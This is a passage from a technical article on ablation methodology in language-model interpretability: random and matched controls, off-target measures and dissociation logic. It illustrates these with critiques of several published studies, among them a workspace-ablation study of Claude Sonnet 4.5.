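where x is the activation vector, μ is the average over all inputs, c is the difference between the two class averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. After the edit both classes have the same average, and no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores its input. Among all linear edits with this guarantee (including those that add a constant), LEACE moves the activations least in average squared distance.

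For example, suppose an activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 100 and 1, and the averages of two classes differ by 1 in each number, so c = (1, 1). An activation that is 10 above average on the first number and average on the second is (10, 0), measured from the average. Projecting out c turns it into (5, −5), while LEACE turns it into about (9.9, −0.1). Over all inputs, the average squared movement is 50.5 for the projection and 1.98 for LEACE. The first number varies so much for other reasons that it is a poor predictor of the class, so LEACE gives it little weight in calculating how far to move the vector.

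A smaller edit should do less collateral damage, although how far an edit moves the activations is an imperfect guide to harm, as the massive activations show. LEACE leaves behind any information that only a nonlinear probe could recover. A random control for LEACE should move the activations as far as LEACE does, since moving them further would hide a real effect.

### Whole matrices against scattered weights

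*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* shows how much the choice of match can affect a result. In the main experiment, researchers took five models of about a billion weights each and zeroed weights in one type of weight matrix in one layer at a time. A separate language model then looked for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning or getting stuck on a phrase, in the damaged models' answers to 20 prompts.

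They zeroed either the 3.8 million key weights or the 103.5 million gate weights in the first 13 of the 26 layers of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. Key weights help attention heads decide which positions to read from, and gate weights control how active each MLP neuron is. For the random control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen weights, in three separate draws. The lengths in the table are probably in words.

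| Weights set to zero | Average answer length | Share of distinct words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4 | 0.471 |
| Key weights | 2.9 | 0.155 |
| Equally many random weights | 27.3 | 0.475 |
| Gate weights | 1.0 | 0.050 |
| Equally many random weights | 36.3 | 0.500 |

Removing 3.8 million weights at random barely changed the length and variety of the answers, so the number of weights removed can't explain the collapse. The key weights and the gate weights clearly matter to this model.

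But the targeted weights also formed complete matrices, while the random ones were scattered. If all of a layer's key weights are zero, every position gets the same attention score, so the heads can no longer attend to some positions more than others. Zeroing the gate has an even broader effect. In this model's MLPs, the gate's output is multiplied, number by number, by the output of another matrix, called "up". If either matrix is zero, every product is zero, and so is the MLP's whole output. Random removal leaves most of a matrix's entries intact, and the layer can usually still work.

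The control therefore compares 13 disabled attention or MLP parts with thinly spread damage. A fairer test would zero other complete matrices of the same size. The value matrices, which determine what information a head copies, would work because they have the same shape as the key matrices in this model.

The gate result also can't be specific to the gate. When the researchers scored the full-strength lesions again, the gate and up lesions had the same figures in every column, as expected if both remove the MLP's entire output. The result doesn't show the loss of one function either. The paper says the gate-lesioned answers collapsed to strings of punctuation, and a model that writes only punctuation will fail any test that requires words.

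Whether removing the targeted weights looks worse than removing random ones also depends on the measure. In the second scoring, 80% of answers had at least one symptom after the key weights were removed, and 83% did after random removal. For the gate weights, the figures were 90% and 97%. The listed symptoms are of damaged sentences and don't fit strings of punctuation well, so the most damaged model didn't get the worst score. The paper also gives conflicting average lengths for the larger random removal, 36.3 in one table and 26.5 in another.

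The study's main claim is that damage to attention and damage to MLPs cause different mixtures of symptoms. Matching the number of weights removed is a poor check on this, because removing equal numbers can disturb a network by very different amounts. In a larger model, Qwen 3B, ablating MLPs moved the internal states about ten times as far at its peak as ablating attention keys did. The researchers therefore also matched lesions by their effects. For each of 96 MLP lesions in two models, they found the attention lesion in the same layer that changed the next-word probabilities by the most similar amount. They then repeated the matching using how far the final internal state moved, and again using both measures together. The median difference between the matched symptom profiles was 27 to 28 percentage points each time.

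This is better evidence than the scattered-weight control, because it addresses the objection that one kind of lesion simply did more damage. But the 27 points should be compared with a baseline, since two lesions of the same kind also give different profiles. In a smaller check with ten symptoms, the profiles for attention keys and MLP matrices were on average 17.3 points apart, while the profiles for two random masks of the same matrix were 13.5 points apart. Any difference between the two kinds of damage is also hard to see in a single case. A classifier that used one lesion's profile to guess whether the lesion was in attention or an MLP was right 55.3% of the time on a model it had not seen, where chance is 50%.

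### The same comparison at three doses

*Artificial Aphasias* compares scattered damage with concentrated damage, which makes it hard to see how the excess depends on the dose. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* applied the same kind of ablation to selected and random units at three doses. The researchers looked for the units behind 67 points of English grammar, such as agreement between subject and verb, in seven language models. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences for each point, and each pair had one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence.

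They used half of the pairs to select the 1% of residual-stream units whose activity differed most reliably between the two versions. They then ablated these units and used the other half to test whether the model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Testing on different sentences keeps chance features of the selection sample from inflating the measured effect. The table shows the average fall in accuracy in percentage points.

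| Ablation | Selected units | Random units | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, 0.5% of units | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| Zero, 1% of units | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| Zero, 5% of units | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| Mean, 1% of units | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

Removing the selected units did the most damage at the 5% dose, but removing random units at that dose did 84% as much. Without a random control, a researcher would probably have preferred the 5% dose because it did twice as much damage as the 1% dose. But the damage beyond what random removal caused was more than twice as large at 1%, which suggests that 1% is the better choice.

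Replacing the units with means also shrank the excess, because the damage from random removal more than tripled while the drop for the selected units hardly changed. In the five models whose averages are close to zero, the two ablations should give nearly the same results for random units, as they did for selected ones. Most of the increase must then have come from GPT-2 and Gemma, where zero and mean results agreed less closely (in Gemma the correlation was 0.766). The average damage from random removal over all seven models rose by 4.14 points, so if the other five didn't change, it must have risen by an average of about 14 points in GPT-2 and Gemma.

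The way the study computed the mean may have contributed. Its description leaves unclear whether each unit was set to its own average or all units were set to one average taken over the whole network. A shared average could be far from a particular unit's normal value, and setting the unit to it could then do more harm than setting it to zero.

Averaging over models also hides large differences between them. When units were set to zero at the 1% dose, accuracy fell by 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, and these two models account for 63% of the total effect. In DeepSeek it fell by only 0.76 points, less than the average drop from random removal across all seven models. The evidence for important grammar units is therefore good in two models and weak in at least one.

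Another control tested whether the selection method would pick much the same units regardless of how the sentences differed. The researchers took only grammatical sentences, randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", and ran the selection on two separate samples. The two sets of units overlapped by about 1%, compared with 63% to 95% with real labels, so the method doesn't just return a fixed group of unusually active units. But in the ablations, the researchers didn't match the random units to the selected ones by layer. In a related search over attention and MLP outputs, the units for subject-verb agreement were mostly in the final layers, and those for several other points of grammar were mostly in the first ones. A random 1% of the whole network wouldn't reproduce either pattern.

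### Selecting without the labels

Parts selected because they respond to some label may also be more active than average, and a random control can't separate these two properties. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) withdrew one of their own claims after running a comparison that can separate the two properties.

They studied a small network that predicts share returns, and used a sparse autoencoder to break its internal states into features. In an earlier version of their paper, they reported features specific to falling markets, with a 14:1 ratio of effect on falling markets to effect on other markets. But three of the network's inputs had also been used to define the market types, and the network had also been trained to name the type. In the new version, they removed both sources of leakage. They also selected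 some features by variance or activity, without using the market type. The table shows how much each ablation changed the network's internal state.

| Features removed | Falling market | Flat market | Rising market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by market type | 0.951 | 0.916 | 0.930 |
| Most variable | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.982 |
| Most active | 0.963 | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Random | 0.243 | 0.194 | 0.120 |

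The first and last rows show that removing the features selected by market type had four to eight times the effect of removing random ones. The middle rows show that removing features chosen without reference to market type had a slightly larger effect. The comparison with random removal therefore shows only that more active features matter more than less active ones.

The random features may have been a particularly easy comparison. Only 67 to 69 of the dictionary's 1,024 features were active in each layer. If Roy and colleagues drew the random features from the full dictionary, a set of 50 would have contained only about three active ones. Removing the other 47 would have had no effect, because they were already zero.

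The last row also gives a baseline for specificity. Removing random features had twice as much effect in falling markets as in rising ones, although nobody had selected them for either. A ratio above 1 between two conditions is weak evidence of specificity unless random removal gives a clearly lower ratio. Removing the features selected by market type had almost the same effect in all three markets, so fixing the leakage may have contributed as much as changing the selection to eliminating the 14:1 ratio.

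Roy and colleagues also ran a random control on the network's output. Removing the last layer's active features raised the squared prediction error by 0.122, while removing equally many random ones raised it by only 0.000019. However, the intact network predicted returns slightly worse than a constant guess would have. As they acknowledge, the comparison shows that the active features influence the output, but it can't show that they support an ability to predict returns.

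### A direction that failed validation

A researcher can replace the random direction with one that came from the same procedure as the direction being tested but predicts the behaviour poorly. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) did this in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, a study of why language models give up correct answers. They asked eight models factual questions, objected to the answers, and recorded whether a model that had been right switched to a wrong answer.

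For each model they computed the average difference between its activations when it switched and when it held firm on the same question. They then tested how well this direction separated the two outcomes on questions left out of the calculation. To pass, the direction needed an AUC of at least 0.70 and had to beat a threshold based on shuffled labels. They projected the direction out of the residual stream at every layer in three models. The changes are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

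| Model | AUC | Validation | Change in switching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | failed | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | passed | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | passed | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 17.8% to 13.0%. Aamir and Bin Adil treat the failed direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B as a negative control. They reason that if projecting out any direction disturbed a model enough to change its behaviour, projecting out this one should have changed it too. They conclude that the ablation in the larger model removed a specific mechanism.

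The control is too weak to support that conclusion. Its interval, −5.9 to +2.1, includes the −4.8 found in the larger model. The two estimates differ by 2.7 points, with an approximate 95% interval of −8.0 to +2.6 for the difference, so the failed direction could have had as large an effect as the successful one.

The control also ran in a different model, with fewer attention heads and shorter activation vectors, so even a precise result of zero would reveal little about how Qwen2.5-7B responds to a disturbance. The same problem limits the Llama result, although its interval excludes a fall of 4.8 points. It shows that projecting out a direction at every layer doesn't always reduce switching, but it doesn't show that the reduction in Qwen2.5-7B was specific.

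The failed direction still carried some information about switching, since it fell short of 0.70 but beat its shuffled-label threshold of 0.580. An effect from removing it could therefore have come from either general disturbance or the loss of a weak but real signal.

General damage could plausibly lower the switching rate as well as raise it. A damaged model might be less sensitive to the user's objection, or repeat its previous answer, and either would look like greater firmness. Aamir and Bin Adil partly address this by comparing only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the ablation. That excludes cases where the ablation spoiled the first answer, but a model can answer a short factual question correctly and still handle the rest of the conversation badly. Ruling out such damage would require an off-target measure, such as whether the model still accepts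 a valid correction.

A better negative control was already available. To set the validation threshold, they had shuffled the outcome labels 20 times for each model and tested the resulting directions. Ablating those directions in Qwen2.5-7B would have kept the model, layers and method of construction the same. Directions fitted to shuffled labels also tend to lie where the activations vary most, so they would probably match the real direction's variance better than purely random ones.

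## How can one show that a specific ability was lost?

A random control shows whether it mattered which parts the researcher removed, but not what the network lost. To show that the network lost a specific ability, the researcher must also show that it kept others. Off-target measures test abilities that the ablation should leave intact, but each one misses some kinds of damage.

### Measuring the rest of the network

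A common off-target measure is perplexity on ordinary text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Perplexity is based on the average loss over all tokens, so it can hide the loss of an ability that few tokens depend on. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on arithmetic, and an ablation cuts the probability of the right token there from 50% to 0.05%. The model can no longer do arithmetic, but a perplexity of 10 rises only to 10.07. Perplexity also misses errors that build up in the model's own writing, because the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text instead of its own output.

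Another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the ablated model's predictions with those of the intact model:

divergence = Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w))

where p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that the intact and ablated models give to token w. If the correct token's probability falls from 40% to 20% at one position and rises from 20% to 40% at another, perplexity stays the same, but the divergence is positive at both. It can't tell harmless changes from harmful ones, though. A model that now prefers "couch" to "sofa" may diverge as much as one that prefers "tiger". Its average can also hide a rare loss, just as perplexity can.

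Broad knowledge tests cover facts that ordinary text seldom requires. They are usually multiple-choice, so they miss damage to a model's ability to write, as the super-weight experiments showed.

To catch that damage, researchers can check whether the text the model writes is broken. *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) counts a text as degenerate if it repeats itself mechanically at length, is too garbled to read normally, or has no real content. Short repetitions, lists, code and a single unfinished sentence at the end don't count. Fluent text can pass this check even if it is false or irrelevant.

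Intact models also write some degenerate text, so an ablation study needs a baseline rate. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), 6.8% of outputs contained degenerate text, with rates ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) reports a baseline and a random control for an experiment that removed learned features linked to storytelling.

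| Degenerate outputs | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Equally many random features removed | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| Storytelling features removed | 12.7% | 14.1% |

Removing the storytelling features broke more texts than random removal did, so the lower storytelling ratings could have come from the broken texts alone. To test this, the researchers dropped every prompt that produced a degenerate text before or after the ablation and compared the ratings again. No effect changed by more than 0.11 on a five-point scale, and each was still larger than under any of the ten random removals. This is good evidence that repetition didn't cause the drop. However, the check keeps only the prompts the model handled best, and the remaining texts may have milder damage that no repetition score detects.

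Automatic graders can also misjudge broken text. In *Centered Ablation* (2026), one grader labeled 1.7% of a set of degenerate outputs harmful, while another labeled 98.3% of the same outputs harmful.

### Why the harder task fails first

When one ability collapses and another survives, neuropsychologists call the pattern a single dissociation. Damage that affects the whole network equally can also produce this pattern, so it is weaker evidence of a specific loss than it seems.

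In a hypothetical network, an output unit adds up its weighted inputs and squashes the sum to a value between 0 and 1. An answer counts as right if this value exceeds 0.9, which requires a sum above about 2.2. When the network is intact, an easy item gives a sum of 10 and a hard one gives 4. A researcher then shrinks all the unit's weights by the same proportion.

| Reduction in every weight | Easy item's sum | Hard item's sum | Correct answers |
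|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 4 | both |
| 20% | 8 | 3.2 | both |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | easy item only |
| 80% | 2 | 0.8 | neither |

At 50%, the network gets every easy item right and every hard one wrong, although the damage was the same for both. Someone who tested only that dose might conclude that the ablation had removed whatever handles the hard items.

Bullinaria's 2005 book chapter *Connectionist Neuropsychology* reports this effect in small trained networks. He trained them on regular items, which follow a shared rule, and irregular ones, which don't. The networks learned regular and frequent items first, and their outputs for those items ended up furthest from the threshold. When he removed connections at random, the items learned first tended to fail last. Removing units, shrinking all the weights or adding noise to them also harmed irregular items more than regular ones.

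Tasks with many steps are also fragile because errors compound across steps. If damage lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 90%, accuracy on a one-step task falls by 9 points, but accuracy on a task with ten independent steps falls from about 90% to 35%. An ablation that appears to remove multi-step reasoning may therefore have only made every step slightly less reliable.

A researcher can guard against this by choosing off-target tasks that are at least as fragile as the task under study. Accuracy in the intact model is a poor measure of fragility, since the model starts out correct on both items in the table. A better test is to remove random parts in increasing numbers and see which task fails first. If the targeted ablation breaks the sturdier task but not the more fragile one, uniform damage is an unlikely explanation.

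### Double dissociations

In a double dissociation, one ablation mainly harms performance on the first task and another mainly harms performance on the second. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this pattern, because performance would then fall more on the harder task both times. But two different amounts of the same damage can also produce the pattern if performance on the two tasks declines at different rates.

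| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Light damage | 60% | 90% |
| Heavy damage | 40% | 10% |

Suppose a lightly damaged network does better on task 2 than on task 1, and a heavily damaged network shows the reverse. If the lightly damaged network still outperforms the other on both tasks, the amount of damage alone can explain this pattern. Bullinaria calls such cases resource artefacts. To rule them out, researchers should compare the two ablations on each task and check that each does more harm than the other on the task it is supposed to impair.

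Neuropsychologists have traditionally taken a double dissociation as evidence for separate mental modules. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) challenged that inference with a network that pronounces written words via their meaning and has no separate components. After damage, the network showed a double dissociation between concrete words (such as "chair") and abstract ones (such as "truth"). Two patients had shown a similar contrast: one read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, while the other read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words.

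Cutting the network's connections on the direct path from letters towards meaning mainly harmed abstract words. Cutting its connections to "clean-up" units, which help the network settle on the right meaning, mainly harmed concrete words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that the concrete words had more semantic features, so they made better use of the clean-up connections and depended less on the direct path. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, but to different degrees.

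Plaut also examined how much lesions of equal size varied in their effects, and concluded that single cases can be misleading. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues more generally that apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism are the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose 1,000 random lesions affect two tasks equally on average, and the difference in accuracy between the tasks has a standard deviation of 10 points. About 23 lesions will then leave accuracy more than 20 points higher on the first task, and about 23 will leave it that much higher on the second. A researcher who tries many ablations and reports the most selective ones can therefore find a double dissociation by chance. Testing the chosen ablations again on new examples helps only if the variation comes from the examples. If it comes from the lesions, the researcher needs to compare the chosen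 ablations with the whole range of random ones.

Bullinaria replies that his disagreement with Plaut is mostly about what counts as a module, since the two damaged sites did contribute differently to the two kinds of word. Bullinaria and Nick Chater had earlier found that damage spread over a whole network produced only single dissociations, provided the network was large enough. In small networks, a single unit could matter so much that it acted as a module, which produced apparent double dissociations that disappeared when the networks grew. Even so, Bullinaria describes how damage to a whole network can produce a strong double dissociation between frequent items that break a rule and rare items that follow it. Frequency protects the first group and regularity protects the second, and which group fails faster can depend on the kind of damage. Anyone comparing two abilities of a language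 model faces the same difficulty, because one may have been more common in training and the other more regular.

Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), shows that even an extreme double dissociation doesn't prove that two tasks rely on separate systems. One person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, but the same digestive system handles both foods with only small differences. Two tasks can likewise share nearly all their machinery, and damage can still impair just one of them if it hits the small part that only that task needs. Even when two tasks use exactly the same parts, damage may impair only one because the other has a backup. Self-repair makes this a practical problem for ablation, since removing a head that serves two tasks could harm only the task that later layers can't restore.

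Kadlec and van Rooij point to a stronger pattern, called a reversed association, that does imply at least two underlying processes. Performance on the two tasks improves together across some conditions, but across others it improves on one task and worsens on the other. Three ablations that leave accuracies on the two tasks of (40%, 40%), (60%, 60%) and (80%, 50%) would show this pattern, if the differences are larger than the measurement error. If performance on each task always rose or always fell with a single underlying quantity, accuracy on the second task could not rise and then fall as accuracy on the first increased.

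Most ablation studies don't need to prove that modules exist. A double dissociation that passes these checks shows that two sets of parts contribute differently to two tasks, but it doesn't justify calling one set "the arithmetic module".

### Specificity across six tasks

Li and Subramani made this kind of same-task comparison in the circuit study described earlier. Their measure of necessity compares each circuit with its matched random set:

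necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

With accuracies of 80%, 30% and 90%, for example, necessity is 50/90, or about 0.56. They measured specificity separately:

specificity gap = drop on a task without its own circuit − average drop on that task without each other task's circuit

Because both drops are on the same task, its difficulty can't create the gap. A circuit that is more damaging in general still can.

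| | Circuit 1 removed | Circuit 2 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop on task 1 | 10 points | 30 points |
| Drop on task 2 | 40 points | 60 points |

In this invented case, task 2 is more fragile than task 1, and removing circuit 2 damages both tasks more than removing circuit 1 does. The gap is −20 for task 1 and +20 for task 2, so circuit 2 looks specific if we consider only task 2. The average gap is zero, as it should be. Averaging over tasks removes the false appearance of specificity as long as the effects of task fragility and general circuit damage are additive, as they are here.

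Li and Subramani scored components with integrated gradients and relevance patching, which both estimate how much each component contributes without ablating it. They then tested every circuit on 200 new examples per task, first with zero ablation and later with mean ablation.

| Circuit and scoring method | Necessity, zeros | Necessity, means | Gap in points, zeros | Gap in points, means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
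| Heads and MLP blocks, integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| MLP neurons, integrated gradients | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| MLP neurons, relevance patching | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The circuits in the first row have the highest necessity and the lowest specificity. With only the random control, they would have ranked best of the four. The main conclusions also held with means.

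Results varied widely between tasks. Circuits for Boolean logic had low necessity. This is unsurprising in Gemma-2-2B, which got only 51% of true-or-false answers right even when intact. In the names task, removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. An extra experiment with learned features in Gemma-2-2B suggests why. Removing the 256 features that most of the sentences shared left accuracy at 100%, but removing each sentence's own most important features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less probable. The features that pick the name seem to differ from sentence to sentence, so a circuit built from shared parts misses them.

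Addition was the only clear exception to the low specificity of heads and MLP blocks. Removing the components that were in the addition circuit but not in the comparison task's circuit eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on other tasks.

The larger circuits show low specificity partly because ablating them removes so much of the model. For addition in Llama-3.2-3B, the top 10% of components included all 28 of the model's MLP blocks. Zeroing that circuit silences every MLP, which should damage almost any ability. It also leaves no MLP blocks outside the circuit for a properly matched random set, so the necessity score has to be based on a comparison with a lighter removal. The circuits for other tasks also contained most of the MLP blocks. These ablations may therefore be too broad to show whether smaller parts of the same circuits are specific.

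Removing a neuron circuit takes out much less, but it also causes general damage. In Gemma-2-2B, removing a task's own neuron circuit eliminated all accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of accuracy on three other tasks. Removing another task's circuit still reduced accuracy on these four tasks by 26% to 31%. Circuits of learned features had nearly the same average gap as neuron circuits (28.3% of baseline accuracy compared with 29.7%), with about a tenth as many units.

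### A lesion that breaks the whole model

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, asked whether language models have a core of weights that matters in English, Chinese and French alike. They trained each of six models further on books in each language. For each language, they scored every weight by multiplying its size by the total size of its gradients, which measure how strongly the loss responds to changes in that weight. They then added each weight's three scores and set the top 1% of weights in each part of each layer to zero.

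Cui and colleagues then tested how well the models' activations predicted brain activity, using existing recordings of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language inside a brain scanner. For each small region of the brain, they fitted a linear model to predict its activity from the language model's final layer. Removing the shared core reduced the correlation between predicted and actual activity by 60.32% on average.

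However, the same ablation raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. The model chooses among roughly 150,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a perplexity of about 150,000. The damaged model's perplexity was some 25 times higher, which means it was often confidently wrong. Any measure that relies on meaningful activations would probably get worse, whether or not it had anything to do with the brain.

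Cui and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They think two findings make purely general damage less plausible without ruling it out. Removing random weights did less harm, and the loss was greatest in brain regions that process language. As discussed earlier, the random control would probably miss any single critical weight. The location of the loss is weak evidence because the intact models already predicted those regions best. If the correlation fell by 60% everywhere, a region at 0.20 would lose 0.12 and one at 0.05 would lose only 0.03.

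Their language-specific ablations provide better evidence. These removed the 1% of weights most specifically important to one language and left the models largely working. In the one model shown in detail, removing a language's weights made predictions of brain activity worsen most for native speakers of that language. General damage would not easily produce this match between the ablated language and the listener's.

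### Matching overall performance

Cui and colleagues propose two further tests for the shared core. A dose curve would show whether brain prediction falls while the model is still working. A matched-performance control would compare ablations that do the same overall harm, even if they remove very different numbers of weights.

The researcher records the perplexity after the targeted ablation. They then remove random parts of the intact model, in increasing numbers, until perplexity reaches the same level, and compare the ability under study in the two ablated models.

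| Ablation | Perplexity | Ability under study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 80% |
| Targeted, 1% of weights | 20 | 40% |
| Random, 1% of weights | 7.2 | 79% |
| Random, 6% of weights | 20 | 65% |

The targeted ablation lowers the ability by 39 points more than removing the same number of random weights does, and by 25 points more than a larger random removal that does the same overall harm. General damage could therefore explain 14 of the 39 points. If the larger random removal had also lowered the ability to 40%, there would be no evidence of a specific loss.

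The control works only while the ability can still fall further. At a perplexity of 3.8 million, almost any ability is likely to be near its minimum under both ablations, so the comparison would show little difference even if the targeted parts had a special role. The researcher needs to reduce the dose before making the comparison.

Models matched on one measure can still differ on others. For example, one of two models with a perplexity of 20 may produce far more repetitive text than the other. Matching on two measures, as *Artificial Aphasias* did, reduces this problem. Matching can also remove part of the real effect. If the ability under study helps to predict ordinary text, losing it raises perplexity, and a researcher who matches on perplexity will count that rise as general damage.

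### Three criteria for a specific effect

Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, set out what a specific effect should look like. They were looking for features that detect grammatical errors and make ungrammatical sentences less probable. Removing such a feature should make those sentences more probable without affecting well-formed ones. They required three things of each ablation:

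1. Ungrammatical sentences become more probable, and significantly more so than after removing equally many random features.
2. The average log-probability of grammatical sentences changes by less than 0.05 (about 5% in probability), and does not differ significantly from the change under random removal.
3. The effect favours ungrammatical sentences over grammatical ones, and significantly more so than under random removal.

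They tested 13 kinds of grammatical rule in six models, choosing the features whose activity rose most on ungrammatical sentences. Depending on the model, the first criterion held for 6 to 13 of the rules, but the second held for at most 6. Only one rule in one model, GPT-2, met all three criteria at the same layer with the required significance.

An experiment on subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 shows why the first criterion is not enough by itself. Removing 15 features raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.263, while removing random features lowered it by 0.021. But removing the 15 features also raised the log-probability of grammatical sentences by 0.229, or 87% as much. The features affected sentences in general, and a test on ungrammatical sentences alone would have missed this.

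A network may not rely on the features that respond selectively. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) grouped the units of four image networks by how selectively and how strongly they responded to a class. Removing the most selective units did much more harm when those units were also highly active. Many other selective groups carried enough information for a probe to identify the class, but removing them had little effect.

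The formula for Hardy and Padó's third criterion is flawed. They describe the criterion as comparing the ablation's effects on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but the formula subtracts the ablated model's scores for the two sentences, so the result includes any preference the model already had. For subject–verb agreement, the effect on ungrammatical sentences was larger by 0.034, compared with 0.001 under random removal, yet the rule failed because the ablated model still preferred the grammatical sentences. If we subtract the effects instead, the ablation favoured ungrammatical sentences more than random removal did for 12 of the 13 rules in the GPT-2 layers they report, although some of the differences are tiny. The features are therefore somewhat more selective than the published counts suggest, but most rules still fail the second criterion.

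The second criterion is too strict in a different way, because with thousands of sentences, even a negligible difference from random removal can be statistically significant. For irregular word forms, the targeted ablation failed this criterion even though it did less off-target harm, changing grammatical sentences by 0.016 compared with 0.029 for random removal. A limit on the size of the change, such as their 0.05, is a better test of whether other abilities survived than requiring no significant difference.

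## How did the 2026 workspace study separate lost reasoning from damage?

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that they could remove most of a language model's ability to reason silently while it still wrote fluent text. General damage could produce a similar result, because multi-step reasoning tends to fail early when a network gets worse at everything. The researchers tested for this with random directions, disturbances of equal size and a range of other tasks. Some of these experiments address this possibility much better than others.

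The term "global workspace" in the title comes from a neuroscience theory. It holds that a small part of what the brain processes becomes available to many of its systems at once, such as those for speech and planning, while everything else stays local. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something that works similarly in language models. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

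### What they removed

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, gives every token in the model's vocabulary its own direction in the residual stream. For each layer l, they calculate how a small change at one token position would change the final layer at that position and all later ones. They then average the result over positions and 1,000 samples of text:

J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t), with t′ ≥ t

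where h_l(t) is the residual stream at layer l and position t. Multiplying J(l) by the matrix that turns the final layer into token scores yields one direction per token. Activity along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, in an average context, to say "spider" now or later.

The lens often picks up words that the model never writes. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, the study's main model, processes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

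Typically, only about 25 of these lens directions are active above chance at one position. The J-space is everything that can be built from such a small set of directions. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues find that the J-space acts like a workspace from about layer 38 to 92, where layers are numbered from 0 to 100 by depth.

The study ablates the workspace by projecting out the ten strongest lens directions at each token position and layer within a band. It spares any token among the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation doesn't just delete the word the model was about to output. The light, medium and heavy doses differ in the range of layers they cover. As a control, the study projects out random directions over the medium range.

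Random directions are a weak comparison here, because they probably hold much less of the signal than the ten strongest lens directions. If removing random directions did no harm, that would show that projecting out ten directions isn't damaging in itself, but not that the lens directions have a special role in reasoning.

Normalisation is unlikely to explain much of the effect. Even if an ablation removed 10% of the squared length, the next normalisation layer would scale up the rest by only about 5%. Repetition is a larger risk, because the ablation removes the strongest directions again at every layer in the band.

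### Two-step questions and ordinary text

Gurnee and colleagues first tested the ablation on questions that, like the one about the spider, require the model to work out an unstated fact and then use it. The model answered nearly all of them correctly when intact and almost none under heavy ablation.

The researchers also checked how often the ablated model's most likely next token matched the intact model's on ordinary text. At most positions, the ablation disturbed the prediction much less than on the two-step questions. But many next tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, so general damage could produce the same difference.

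The ablated model's mistakes are more informative. In the paper's examples, the right word depended on something the text implied without stating, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The model stayed fluent and chose a plausible but more generic word. In the picture-naming study, calling peas "corn" was likewise a milder failure than making up a word. The paper's examples count against a general breakdown, though the researchers selected them for illustration.

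### Fourteen tasks

The researchers then ran 14 tasks at each of the three doses and compared the scores with those of the intact Sonnet 4.5 and of Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model.

| Tasks | What the model has to produce | Result of the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge), odd-one-out, sentiment, grammatical acceptability | a choice or a label | at or near the intact score, even under heavy ablation |
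| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | a phrase copied from the passage | at or near the intact score, even under heavy ablation |
| Two-step questions, TriviaQA (general knowledge), analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher | an answer in its own words | well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| Translation, summaries, sonnets | longer text | well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), with written steps | a worked solution | much more robust than direct answers |
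| GSM8K, answered directly | a number | much less robust than worked solutions |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that without the J-space, the model can still parse, classify and extract text, but it can't build an abstract picture of the context and write flexibly from it. The comparison with Haiku 4.5 shows that the losses were large, but it doesn't show what caused them, because Haiku 4.5 is a smaller, undamaged model.

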